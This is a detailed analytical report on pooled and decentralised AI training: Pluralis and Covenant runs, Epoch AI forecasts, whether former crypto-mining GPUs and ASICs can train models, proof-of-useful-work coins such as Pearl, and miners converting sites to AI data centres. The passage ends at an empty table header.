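Pluralis also did much of the work itself. It ran every machine in the first and last stages, which had 30% of the network's theoretical computing power, and four machines in each of the five middle stages. If those four were as fast as the others in their stages, Pluralis supplied nearly half of the network's power. Only its machines calculated the averages. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

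For the same theoretical computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. Its training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, stayed slightly higher than in a comparison run on a dedicated cluster, which covered less than half as many steps. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison shows the effect of unreliable machines but not of compression.

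Pluralis allowed about 60 contributed machines at a time, and two-thirds of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join never got in. Its engineers had reasons to keep the network small. They did not add machines to the last stage, although it was the slowest, because more copies would have drifted further apart and slowed learning. Messages that coordinated the machines also took nine to ten times as long when contributors first joined.

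A follow-up in September 2026, Pluralis-13B, was trained on only 62.4 billion tokens. Pluralis describes it as a test of a new design in which machines pass data directly to one another instead of through central software. Participant counts are a poor guide to the size of these runs. According to Pluralis, an earlier model of its own with 7.5 billion parameters used more than 1,700 GPUs over its run. But that model was trained on 36.6 billion tokens, which takes about 1/19 of the compute used for Pluralis-8B.

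### What the pooled compute would cost to rent

The last column of this table prices each run at the two October rates for an H100-hour, assuming 40% utilisation.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | GPUs at one time | Cost to rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² FLOP | up to 112 H100s | $115,000 to $149,000 |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | about 160 B200s | $0.9 million to $1.2 million |
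| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | about 100, mixed | $59,000 to $76,000 |
| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | – | $9,000 to $12,000 |

A start-up with a little over $1 million could therefore rent as much compute as the largest of these networks used, and a research group could rent as much as Pluralis-8B used. Pooling makes sense for people who already own GPUs or who value shared control. Anyone who only wants a capable model can download gpt-oss-120b, which took ten times as much compute to train as Covenant-72B.

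0G Labs, a blockchain company, claims to have trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, on decentralised machines. The claim comes from *DiLoCoX* (2025), a paper the company wrote with researchers at China Mobile. They tested their method on 160 GPUs and used software to slow the links between machines to 1 gigabit per second, which is still about 17 times a typical household's upload speed. No volunteers or paid strangers took part. The paper reports a 357-fold speed-up over ordinary training on the same slow links, not over training in a data centre. The test compared training methods over a short run and did not produce a finished model, so the higher parameter count does not mean that the run was larger than Covenant-72B's.

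### Whether pooled runs can catch up

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4. The compute used in pooled training had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute was growing about 5-fold a year. At those rates the gap shrinks about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI calculates that it would close in five and a half years. However, Epoch AI does not expect pooled training to reach the frontier this decade, because it doubts that the networks can gather enough hardware.

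It is more optimistic about the engineering. With stronger compression, the method behind INTELLECT-1 could in theory handle a model eight times larger, which would justify about 64 times as much compute. Exchanging results while training continues could add another factor of four. Together, these steps lead to

6 × 10²² × 64 × 4 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

about 1/30 of Grok 4. Covenant-72B has since reached roughly the larger model size, but with eight times the compute and not 64, because its developers barely increased the amount of text.

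Epoch AI estimates how far the networks could grow by comparing them with two older ones, Folding@home and Bitcoin. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate the movement of proteins for medical research, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that speed, a network could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin has $30 billion of infrastructure, and an AI data centre built for the same amount could perform 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in one training run. Epoch AI concludes that pooled runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger and that their rapid growth could last three to six years.

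These figures are inconsistent. At 20-fold growth a year, a 50-fold increase would take 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase 2.8 years. Growth would either stop sooner than Epoch AI expects or have to slow down, and either way the networks would take longer to catch up.

The largest pooled runs have not grown 20-fold in 2026 so far. Those that Epoch AI listed in December 2025 used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Covenant-72B is within that range, and the later runs by Pluralis and on Bittensor were smaller. If the earlier trend had continued, the largest run would have reached about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. However, a single year is a weak test of the trend when there are so few large runs.

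The starting point may also be too high. Epoch AI credited Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, with an effective 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 1/300 of a frontier data centre. The technical report on the model implies much less. In each round, a peer processed 30 steps of 192 texts with 2,048 tokens each, or 11.8 million tokens. Twenty peers doing this every 21 minutes perform about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, closer to 1/4,000 of such a data centre. Epoch AI's figure matches the theoretical 8-bit speed of about 24 peers with eight B200s each, so it may not account for the usual losses.

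Adding machines also makes each of them less useful. According to Epoch AI, going from one DiLoCo participant to eight lowers model quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to train an equally good model. A network with Bitcoin's $30 billion could then perform 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but its model would only match one trained on a single cluster with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the level of Grok 4 in 2025. No one has tested DiLoCo with anything like 10,000 participants, so the factor of six is a guess. Newer methods may lose less quality, and a network of a few large sites would avoid most of the loss.

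### What Folding@home and Bitcoin show

Folding@home is the better evidence of how much compute volunteers will contribute. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024) puts its peak at 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, half of Epoch AI's figure, and notes that this was a temporary high in March 2020 and that normal capacity was much lower. Epoch AI's estimate assumes that the peak speed lasts for 100 days and that no time is lost waiting. Folding@home also gave each volunteer a separate task, so slow connections between volunteers hardly mattered.

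Alexander Long of Pluralis argues that paying members could let a network outgrow any single company and train the best models, even if it used its hardware less efficiently. Bitcoin, which pays its miners, used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw 0.24 gigawatts.

Bitcoin shows that investors can raise $30 billion, and also that automatic payments from software can get thousands of people and firms who do not trust one another to buy machines and keep them running for years. But AI training lacks three features that made this possible. First, miners work independently and do not need fast connections. Second, checking a winning guess is trivial, whereas Gauntlet has to run the model on samples of text and can only estimate how useful an update was. Third, Bitcoin's software creates the coins that pay the miners,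 so the network does not need customers. Bitcoin's machines also cannot train AI models, so the comparison provides no evidence about usable hardware.

A pooled training network would need income to pay for billions of dollars' worth of GPUs, and a model that anyone can download for free does not provide it. Pluralis hopes to solve this by never letting a contributor hold the whole model, so people have to pay the network to use it. Pluralis-8B did not test this, because the company ran machines in every stage and could assemble the model itself.

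Contributors can also earn more by renting out their cards since the shortage and rent rises of 2026, so a training network has to offer them something worth at least as much. Epoch AI's earlier forecast suggested that much of the world's stock of AI chips might sit idle for long periods.

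## Evidence from hardware specifications: whether mining machines can train AI models

Bitcoin ASICs cannot train AI models, no matter how many are linked together. Their circuits take an 80-byte summary of a block, run it twice through the SHA-256 hash function and compare the result with a target value. SHA-256 uses whole-number addition, shifts and simple logical operations, which the chip can perform only in one fixed order. Training consists mainly of matrix multiplication, in which a chip multiplies rows of decimal numbers by columns and adds up the products. The ASIC has no circuits for multiplying, almost no memory for parameters and no way to run another program. Each mining machine also has a small control processor, but it is only about as powerful as the one in a home router.

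The GPUs that mined Ethereum are general-purpose chips and can run training software. How well they train models depends on the card and the machine around it, and miners chose both for mining, a very different task.

### What Ethereum mining required

Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, describes the puzzle step by step. The card hashes the block and a guessed number into a 128-byte value. That value points to a position in the large file in the card's memory, and the card reads 128 bytes from there and mixes them in. It does this 64 times, then compares a digest of the result with the target. Each guess therefore involves reading

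64 × 128 bytes = 8,192 bytes

from positions that nobody can predict. Multiplying this by a card's hashrate, the number of guesses it makes per second, gives the amount of data it reads. The RX 590's hashrate in the table comes from Marro and Donno (2021), in *Green NFTs*, and the RTX 3090's from a test in Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022).

| Card | Guesses per second | Data read per second | Specified memory speed | 16-bit arithmetic |
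|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 590 | 27 million | 224 GB | 256 GB/s | 7 teraFLOP/s |
| Nvidia RTX 3090 | 120 million | 983 GB | 936 GB/s | 71 teraFLOP/s |
| Nvidia CMP 170HX (mining only) | 164 million | 1,343 GB | 1,493 GB/s | 51 teraFLOP/s |

All three cards mined at close to the full speed of their memory. The RTX 3090 slightly exceeded its specified memory speed because Tom's Hardware had tuned it for mining. Arithmetic speed hardly affected mining speed. The RTX 3090 mined 4.4 times as fast as the RX 590 but can do ten times as much arithmetic, so hashrate is a poor measure of how much training a card can do.

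Slow links did not reduce mining speed, because each card kept its own copy of the file and needed only a new block summary about every 13 seconds. Miners therefore connected cards through cheap riser cables, which typically used one of the sixteen data lanes in a standard slot.

### A mining rig and a training server

McDonald's *Ethereum Emissions* (2022) studied tens of thousands of machines in one mining pool and found that most of the hashrate came from rigs with about six GPUs. The other parts of a dedicated rig could together run on as little as 20 watts. McDonald also cites November 2021 statistics from HiveOS, a program for managing rigs, in which the RTX 3070 made up 17% of Nvidia cards and the 8 GB RX 580 made up 33% of AMD cards.

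The next table compares a typical rig of six RTX 3070s with Nvidia's DGX H100, a standard training server.

| | Mining rig, six RTX 3070s | DGX H100, eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | about 240 teraFLOP/s | about 7,900 teraFLOP/s |
| GPU memory | 48 GB | 640 GB |
| Link to each card, each way | 1 GB/s or less | 450 GB/s |
| Host processor | two cores | 112 cores |
| Host memory | 4 to 8 GB | 2,000 GB |
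| Storage | USB stick or small drive | about 30,000 GB |
| Network | home or office internet | eight links of 400 gigabits per second |

On paper, the server is about 33 times as fast as the mining machine, and its links are more than 330 times as fast. When eight GPUs split all the data of a 7-billion-parameter model between them, each sends about 37 GB per update, which would take at least 37 seconds through a riser cable. Offloading data to the host's memory would not work either, because the model needs 84 GB there and the host has only 8 GB.

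An owner can fix some of these problems by moving the cards to a better machine. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that eight RTX 3090s in a properly equipped computer could train a billion-parameter model in 30 days. But an ordinary desktop board does not have enough data lanes to run six cards at full speed, so the owner needs a server board, a better processor, more memory and larger drives. Only the cards and perhaps the power supplies can be reused.

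### Nvidia's mining-only cards

In February 2021 Nvidia announced the CMP series, mining cards without display outputs, because it wanted to leave its gaming cards to gamers. Xing used Nvidia's reported CMP revenue of about $550 million and market prices to estimate that the company sold between 460,000 and 640,000 of the cards, not counting sales in other years or the older P106 and P104 series. McDonald estimated from similar revenue figures that the CMP cards provided about 28 trillion guesses per second (28 TH/s), roughly 3% of the Ethereum network's total before the Merge.

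The CMP 170HX, the fastest of Nvidia's mining cards, uses the same chip design as the A100. Nvidia restricted its fused multiply-add instruction, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of these steps. The restriction cuts the card's 32-bit speed from an expected 12.6 teraFLOP/s to 0.39, or about 1/32. niconiconi reports in *All GB/s without FLOPS* that the integer operations needed for mining still run at nearly full speed. Nvidia also limited the card to 8 GB of memory and a link to the host computer of about 1 GB per second.

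Xing got around part of the restriction by recompiling software to multiply and add in separate steps. This made 32-bit arithmetic more than 15 times faster and more than tripled the speed of some language models. The other cards in the series have similar problems. In *CMP 90HX for non-FP32 workloads*, the Folding@home volunteer lukash found that the CMP 90HX, a relative of the RTX 3080, earned 200,000 to 400,000 points a day, while an ordinary RTX 3080 earned about 7 million.

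In the summer of 2026, hobbyists found a way to remove most of the restrictions on the CMP 170HX. Benchmarks posted in NVIDIA Developer Forums' *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)* (2026) show unlocked cards with 64 GB of memory reaching 163 teraFLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Eight of them ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, at 30 tokens per second. The price of a card rose from $150 or $200 to about $1,300 within weeks. Even at that price, eight cards with 512 GB in total cost roughly $10,400, while one RTX PRO 6000 with 96 GB costs $16,000.

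These are users' own measurements of an unofficial modification. One user warned that the 64 GB mode was unproven for continuous use and that software could not unlock some early cards. The posts also cover only running models, not training them. The supply is also small. Xing's estimates imply that Nvidia sold 12,000 to 37,000 of the 170HX. If all of them still worked and could be unlocked, they would equal 2,000 to 6,000 H100s on paper.

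### An upper bound for the Ethereum fleet

The theoretical power of the whole fleet was much larger. On 6 September 2022, nine days before the Merge, Ethereum's hashrate was about 874 TH/s, according to Harper and Vera (2022), in *How Much ETH Hashrate Can Ethereum Classic and Other Coins Absorb?*. If RTX 3090s had done all the mining, the fleet would have consisted of

874 × 10¹² ÷ (120 × 10⁶) ≈ 7.3 million cards.

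The H100's speed in the same 16-bit mode is 989 teraFLOP/s, so these cards would equal

7.3 million × 71 ÷ 989 ≈ 520,000 H100-equivalents.

That is about 3% of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 and about 1% of the stock projected for the end of 2026.

Repeating the calculation with the RX 590 gives 32 million cards but only 230,000 H100-equivalents. This is more than four times as many cards with less than half the combined arithmetic speed, because the older card's arithmetic speed is much lower relative to its guessing speed.

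Estimates of electricity use help to choose between the two GPU counts. Thirty-two million RX 590s at 163 watts each would draw 5.2 gigawatts. McDonald estimates that the network's draw peaked at 3.3 gigawatts in May 2022, with an upper bound of 4.6. Harper and Vera's average efficiency figure, taken from industry data, implies about 2.2 gigawatts in September, close to the 2.4 that 7.3 million RTX 3090s would draw. The real fleet was therefore more modern than a fleet of RX 590s, although miners also tuned old cards to use less power. Tom's Hardware guessed that about 20 million GPUs of many kinds took part.

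The true figure was probably lower than 520,000, because so many miners used RX 580s and other old cards. It could in principle have been higher, because a few cards, such as the RTX 2080 Ti, have more arithmetic capacity relative to their guessing rate than the RTX 3090.

### From the bound to usable compute

ASICs did some of the mining, so the bound has to exclude their share. Alexander Neumueller, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, notes that Ethereum ASICs had few advantages over GPUs until shortly before the Merge. *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (DSHR's Blog, 2022) says most miners used high-end GPUs and a few used Bitmain's E9, an ASIC released only in July 2022. Some companies, including BIT Mining, relied on ASICs, according to The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge*. These sources don't establish what share of the hashrate came from ASICs, but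 each 10% lowers the bound by about 52,000 H100-equivalents.

Electricity costs rule out many of the older cards. Matching one H100 on paper takes 14 RTX 3090s, which draw about 4.6 kilowatts, or 139 RX 590s, which draw 23. At $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the RTX 3090s cost about $0.69 an hour to run and the RX 590s $3.40. Renting an H100 costs $2.74 an hour, electricity included. Owners with very cheap power could run the old cards for less than the rental price, but training would use more electricity than mining did. McDonald found that cards drew only about 74% of their nominal power while mining, because mining left much of the chip little used.

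Insufficient memory rules out more of the mining cards. An 8 GB card can train a model of at most 500 million parameters by the standard method, and both of the common cards in the HiveOS data have 8 GB. Pluralis required cards with 24 GB for its pooled training runs. The RTX 3090 was almost the only gaming card with that much memory that miners could buy before the Merge.

Slow links are a smaller obstacle than the table of specifications suggests, as long as the software avoids exchanging parameters frequently. A rig can use pipeline parallelism, which gives each card its own layers of the model, as Pluralis did between separate machines. In tests on unlocked 170HX cards, splitting every layer of a 72-billion-parameter model between two cards made them read prompts less than half as fast as one card alone, whereas giving each card its own layers caused almost no slowdown. Training across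 several rigs would require low-communication methods, with the losses they bring.

Age matters too, because many of these cards are now five to nine years old. Mining GPUs can last longer than the two-year maximum that Marro and Donno assumed, since RX 580s from 2017 were still the most common AMD cards in the HiveOS data in late 2021. But fans and memory chips wear out, and AMD's main AI software no longer supports the RX 500 series.

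The next table turns these points into a rough calculation. Every percentage is an assumption chosen for illustration.

| Discount | Assumption | Share kept | H100-equivalents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | RTX 3090s did all the mining | – | 520,000 |
| ASICs | they provided a tenth of the hashrate | 90% | 470,000 |
| Power cost | half of the rest came from cards too costly to run | 50% | 235,000 |
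| Memory | a quarter of the remaining power is on cards with 12 GB or more | 25% | 59,000 |
| Age | half of these cards still work | 50% | 29,000 |
| Links | training is a third as efficient as in a cluster | 33% | 10,000 |

Ten thousand H100-equivalents could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is more than the legal threshold of 10²⁵ and about 1/15 of the compute used to train Grok 4. Doubling or halving each share would change the estimate greatly, so only its order of magnitude is useful.

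The discount for dispersal is the hardest to estimate. The cards were always spread among multiple owners, and in McDonald's data about a quarter of the hashrate came from machines with fewer cards than a typical rig. For comparison, Pluralis-8B ran on about 60 contributed machines at a time. If the owners of 5% of the suitable cards joined one training run, it would have the equivalent of 500 H100s. The richest small actor can rent more than twice as many H100s for 100 days.

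### Bitpro's estimate

Bloomberg's *AI Needs Specialized Processors. Crypto Miners Say They Have Them* (2023) reports a simpler estimate, made soon after the Merge by Bitpro Consulting, a broker for miners. Bitpro said that 5% to 15% of existing mining GPUs could be repurposed for AI and related work such as computer vision and image generation. Applying these percentages to the upper bound gives 26,000 to 78,000 H100-equivalents. This range is rough because Bitpro counted cards rather than computing power, and the cards with the most memory also tend to be the fastest.

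Bitpro, a broker, can charge more for used mining cards if buyers believe they are good for AI, so it had a reason to exaggerate. That makes its low figure more believable. But Bloomberg's article does not explain how Bitpro arrived at the figure, and "AI and related work" can be much less demanding than training a large model.

Bloomberg also reported that a few Ethereum miners had bought expensive, "over-qualified" chips in 2021 and early 2022, when cheaper ones were unavailable. These purchases probably account for many of the reusable cards. Bitpro estimated that miners spent $15 billion on GPUs in total, nearly twice Harper and Vera's $8 billion estimate of the mining hardware's value just before the Merge.

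### Work that mining cards can still do

These cards are fairly well suited to running small models. To produce each token for a single user, a card has to read all of the model's active parameters from memory, so memory speed is usually the limit, as it was in mining. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 3.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter. In theory, an RTX 3090 could read that 267 times a second and an RX 590 could read it 73 times, so those are the most tokens per second each could produce. A rig with six 8 GB cards can run a separate copy of the model on each card, so it doesn't need fast links between them.

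*The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) reports that vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, supports only Nvidia cards from the 2017 Volta generation onwards. This excludes the GTX 10 series, which many miners bought.

Rendering and image generation also divide easily into separate jobs, because each card can work on its own frame or picture without exchanging data with other cards until it finishes. In the forum tests, an unlocked 170HX generated images and short videos 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as an RTX 3090.

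Small fine-tuning jobs are possible too. If the training texts are short, an 8 GB card has enough memory to fine-tune a 4-bit model with 7 billion parameters using LoRA, and a 24 GB card has enough for one with about 30 billion. Several cards in a rig can each hold a copy of the model and test different settings at the same time.

### Mining by matrix multiplication

Instead of converting mining hardware, some researchers have tried to convert the puzzle. In proof of useful work, the calculation that secures a cryptocurrency is one that somebody wants done anyway. Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, propose a puzzle built on the operation that takes up most of the time in AI training and inference. It works as follows:

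1. A miner chooses two matrices, A and B, that it wants to multiply.
2. A hash of the matrices and the current block determines two further matrices of random-looking noise, E and F.
3. The miner multiplies (A + E) by (B + F) in small blocks and hashes the intermediate results. If a hash falls below the target, the miner wins the reward.
4. The miner subtracts the effect of the noise to recover the product of A and B.

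If single numbers replace the matrices, with A = 3, B = 4, E = 2 and F = 1, the miner calculates (A + E) × (B + F) = 5 × 5 = 25. The noise adds A × F + E × (B + F) = 3 + 10 = 13, and subtracting this from 25 leaves 12, which is A × B.

With completely random noise, step 4 would require two more full multiplications, so mining would triple the arithmetic needed for the useful work. The design therefore builds each noise matrix by multiplying two narrow matrices, much as LoRA builds its weight updates. For n by n matrices and narrow matrices of width r, removing the noise takes about 4r/n as much arithmetic as the main multiplication, or 1.3% when n = 40,000 and r = 128.

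A miner could exploit this shortcut by submitting matrices full of zeros, leaving only the noise, which takes little computation to multiply. Hashing the intermediate results prevents this, because the miner has to work through every block to obtain them. Komargodski and colleagues argue that multiplying zeros then takes as much work as multiplying anything else, but the scheme's security depends on an unproven mathematical conjecture.

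If the scheme works as intended, a company that trains or runs models could collect mining rewards for calculations it was already doing. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski and Weinstein, 2026), a conference version of the paper, calls this "2-for-1". But the property that stops miners from cheating with zeros also lets a miner with no useful work to do earn just as much.

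### Pearl

The cryptocurrency Pearl uses this design. Its network opened on 27 April 2026, according to Philpot (2026) of the mining data company Hashrate Index. *New AI compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that a month later, a tracking site listed an RTX 5090 as earning about $33.80 a day. Basu found a median rental price of $1.20 an hour, or $28.80 a day, for the card on Vast.ai on 31 May, so the listed earnings were about 1.2 times the cost of renting one. People rushed to join until the coin's falling price and growing competition cut their earnings.

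Basu estimated the network in June 2026 at the equivalent of 320,000 RTX 3090s, drawing 112 megawatts. In theoretical 16-bit speed, that equals about 23,000 H100s. In a few weeks, payment had attracted far more consumer hardware than any pooled training run has. But each miner worked alone, so the estimate is only weak evidence of how many cards could train a model together.

Basu found no useful AI output from any of this hardware. He wrote a miner that multiplied random matrices, and a mining pool accepted 44 of its results. He examined the most popular mining program and found thousands of text fragments related to mining but none related to AI models. While running, the program used less than 4 GB of GPU memory and little of the memory bandwidth, which is more consistent with plain matrix multiplication than with running a language model.

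The design openly allows random matrices, so the evidence that they earn rewards is strong. The claim of zero useful output is less certain, because Basu's preprint has a single author, a program can hide its text fragments, and the pool he studied had only 21% of the network's hashrate. Other miners may have run real models, but they had little reason to, since Basu estimates that adding inference would slow mining by 10% to 30%.

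Pearl's partner Together AI sells access to a model at a discount paid for by mining income. Basu points out that this model runs on Together AI's own GPUs, separately from the miners he studied. The coin therefore subsidises some useful work that those miners don't do.

Pearl may have made compute scarcer for small actors. On the marketplace Vast.ai, rents for cheap GPUs rose 38% and the share in use rose from 57% to 94%. Rents for data-centre GPUs, which few people used for Pearl, rose 15% over the same period, so Basu attributes the remaining 23 percentage points to mining. He dates Pearl's launch to March, a month earlier than Philpot does, and part of the increase in use came before late April. Mining more convincingly explains the rise in rents after the release of the popular mining program on 15 May. The median rent of an RTX 3090 had been about $0.15 an hour for six months and reached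 $0.276 within two weeks of the release.

Pearl is poorly suited to training even when a miner supplies real matrices. It accepts only whole numbers from −64 to 64. Developers can round a trained model's numbers that coarsely and still run it, but training normally uses 16-bit floating-point numbers because many updates are so small that this rounding would erase them. Pearl also does not combine the miners' results into one model.

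Other designs make the AI task the puzzle. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) proposes mining by running models, and *SEDULity* (2025) proposes mining by training them. SEDULity inserts pseudo-random choices into the training process so that a miner cannot submit a stolen model or reuse earlier work. Others then check some of the training steps. Checking is the resource-intensive part. In an earlier scheme that Basu describes, saved copies of the model serve as proof of training. One 16-bit copy of a 10-billion-parameter model is 20 GB and takes about 45 minutes to upload over a typical home connection.

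## Evidence from the mining industry: what became of its GPUs and sites

Mining cards' specifications limit what they can do for AI, and their owners' choices after the Merge are further evidence of how well they suited it. The Merge ended Ethereum mining on 15 September 2022, and with it the main source of income from millions of GPUs. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three months later. Few owners had a better use for their cards, so many should have switched to AI if the cards had suited it well.

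This is a flawed natural experiment because cryptocurrency prices had also crashed, so miners who wanted to enter the AI business often could not afford the new servers and staff. Bloomberg noted that Core Scientific, the largest listed Bitcoin miner, went bankrupt the same year. A low rate of conversion may partly reflect miners' finances.

### Where the Ethereum GPUs went

A miner's simplest option was to mine another coin. But just before the Merge, The Block reported that the main alternatives together paid miners just over $1 million a day, compared with about $20 million for Ethereum. Ethan Vera of Luxor, which ran an Ethereum mining pool, predicted that other coins could support only about 100 TH/s, or 11% of Ethereum's hashrate.

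Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023), in *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge*, compared the hashrates of 20 other coins before and after the Merge. The same card makes more guesses per second on some puzzles than on others, so they used the speeds of 12 popular GPUs to convert each increase into Ethereum guesses. The coin Ergo, for example, gained 123 TH/s. Some cards make 2.45 times as many guesses per second on Ergo's puzzle as on Ethereum's, so Ergo had absorbed at least

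123 ÷ 2.45 ≈ 50 TH/s of Ethereum mining.

The next table combines their results with a count that DSHR's Blog quotes for the month after the Merge.

| Time | Share of Ethereum's mining that had moved to other coins |
|---|---|
| Peak, on the day of the Merge | at least 41% |
| One month later | 23% |
| More than five months later | at least 12% |

By the last date, the same amount of mining earned about an eighth of what it had earned on Ethereum. The 12% is close to Vera's forecast. Kiffer and colleagues treat it as a minimum, but the share of GPUs still mining could have been lower, because the 12% includes some ASICs, which can also mine Ethereum Classic.

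Hashrate data cannot show what happened to the other 88%, because a card that stops mining disappears from the data whether its owner sells it, switches it off or uses it for AI. Vera estimated that 20% to 30% of miners shut down on the first day, according to The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* (2022). Others had sold their cards beforehand, and prices for used cards were already falling. Kiffer and colleagues mention that some miners rented out their cards through marketplaces, but do not say how many.

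Companies also reused Ethereum mining sites for Bitcoin. Two weeks after the Merge, Vera estimated that about 4% of Bitcoin's computing power came from sites that had switched from Ethereum mining. Companies at those sites had replaced GPUs, which can train AI models, with Bitcoin mining machines that cannot.

Most Ethereum miners were individuals or small businesses that publish no accounts. The best evidence on AI use comes from a few listed companies, which had more money and better hardware than a typical miner.

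### Hive and Hut 8

Hive Blockchain, a Canadian company now called HIVE Digital Technologies, had about 38,000 GPUs when Ethereum mining ended. In mid-2023 it was using 500 of them, or 1.3%, in a project to rent out AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Miner Pivots 38,000 GPUs From Crypto to AI*. Hive expected the 500 GPUs to earn about $1 million a year, which is $2,000 per GPU, or 23 cents per GPU-hour.

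Hive reports this income as high-performance computing (HPC), a category that covers AI, graphics rendering and other heavy calculations. The figure for the year to March 2024 comes from Finance Magnates' *Crypto Miner HIVE Sees 8% Revenue Growth, Expands into AI Computing*, and the later ones from results that HIVE Digital Technologies (2026) published in June.

| Year to March | HPC revenue | Share of Hive's revenue |
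|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.4 million | 3% |
| 2025 | $10.0 million | 9% |
| 2026 | $19.5 million | 7% |

Hive was renting out about 4,000 GPUs in early 2025, and not all of them were old mining cards. HIVE Digital Technologies' *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2025) lists the A4000, A5000, A40 and H100. The three A-series models are professional cards with 16 to 48 GB of memory. They probably came from the mining fleet, since Nvidia was selling that generation in early 2021, when Hive bought $66 million worth of GPUs from it. The H100s did not, because that chip came out as Ethereum mining was ending.

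Even if all 4,000 had been mining cards, Hive would have converted only 11% of its fleet in more than two years. That fits Bitpro's estimate of 5% to 15%. Hive's professional cards were better than most miners' hardware, so the share converted across the whole Ethereum fleet was probably lower. Hive also had to put the cards into new servers and move them to third-party data centres in Montreal and Stockholm.

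By a rough estimate, Hive's old cards earned at most three-quarters of its HPC income in 2026, and probably less. According to Medici List's *HIVE Digital Technologies Ltd* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's annual report, Hive rented out about 5,000 A-series and H-series GPUs on demand and 360 newer H200s on fixed terms, at $1.45 to $1.85 an hour. In constant use, the H200s would earn $4.6 million to $5.8 million a year, about a quarter of Hive's annual HPC income at the time. The on-demand GPUs would account for the rest, but they included H100s as well as the old cards.

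Newly bought chips have since become more important. In May 2026 Hive put 504 B200s into service, which raised its contracted HPC income from about $20 million a year to $35 million. That is about $30,000 a year for each B200, compared with about $3,600 for each of the roughly 5,500 GPUs Hive already had.

Hut 8, another Canadian miner, earned about $16.9 million from HPC in 2022, or 11% of its revenue, according to Bloomberg. This figure is limited evidence of conversion, because Hut 8 had been in the HPC business for a year and so must have started while its GPUs could still mine Ethereum. Only the last three and a half months of 2022 came after the Merge. Hut 8 did not tell Bloomberg how much of the income came from former mining cards, and its chief executive at the time, Jaime Leverton, spoke of converting the company's mining infrastructure to "new cards and workloads".

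### CoreWeave

CoreWeave is the best-known company to have moved from mining to AI. Three former commodity traders founded it in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, to mine Ethereum in New Jersey, and turned towards AI data centres after cryptocurrency prices fell in 2018, according to The Next Platform's *CoreWeave’s 250,000-Strong GPU Fleet Undercuts The Big Clouds*. Mining still provided $9.7 million of CoreWeave's $15.8 million revenue in 2022, according to The Block's report on its IPO filing.

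Revenue rose to $229 million in 2023 and $1.92 billion in 2024, according to TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Reports $1.9B AI Revenue in IPO with 62% Margin* (2025). The old cards can explain very little of this growth. Ethereum mining lasted for eight and a half months of 2022, so over a full year the cards would have earned

$9.7 million × 12 ÷ 8.5 ≈ $13.7 million.

If they had earned as much from AI customers, they would have provided 6% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2023 and 0.7% in 2024. The company grew by buying new data-centre GPUs and had about 250,000 GPUs when it filed for its listing. Its founders got an early start and experience running GPUs from mining. Vera told Bloomberg that miners' experience managing energy could give them an edge in AI, but that competing with Microsoft and Amazon "won't be a cakewalk".

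### Bitcoin mines become AI data centres

Since about 2024, Bitcoin miners have converted sites on a much larger scale. They have no GPUs to reuse because they mine with ASICs, which cannot do AI work. PC Gamer's *Ever-opportunistic bitcoin miners in the US*, citing a report by Wired, describes the usual arrangement, in which the operator removes the mining machines, keeps the building and its power supply, and finds a tenant that brings its own GPUs.

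Companies describe these sites in megawatts of either utility capacity or IT capacity. Utility capacity is the power a site can draw from the grid, and IT capacity is the power left for the computers after cooling and other needs. Hut 8's one-gigawatt Beacon Point campus in Texas will have 704 megawatts of IT capacity, according to The Block's *Hut 8 fully commercializes 1 GW Texas AI campus* (2026).

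The table covers five companies as of autumn 2026. The contracted totals for Hut 8, Core Scientific and Cipher date from July and come from Sandmark's *Three Bitcoin Miners Control Two-Thirds of Sector's AI Deals*. Riot's come from Asianet Newsable's *RIOT Stock Heads For Biggest Weekly Gain In 5 Months*, and TeraWulf's from The Block's *TeraWulf's bitcoin mining revenue falls 69% as HPC leasing surges* (2026). NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026) gives the capacity Core Scientific was already billing customers for.

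| Company | Contracted for AI | Earning revenue | Known tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
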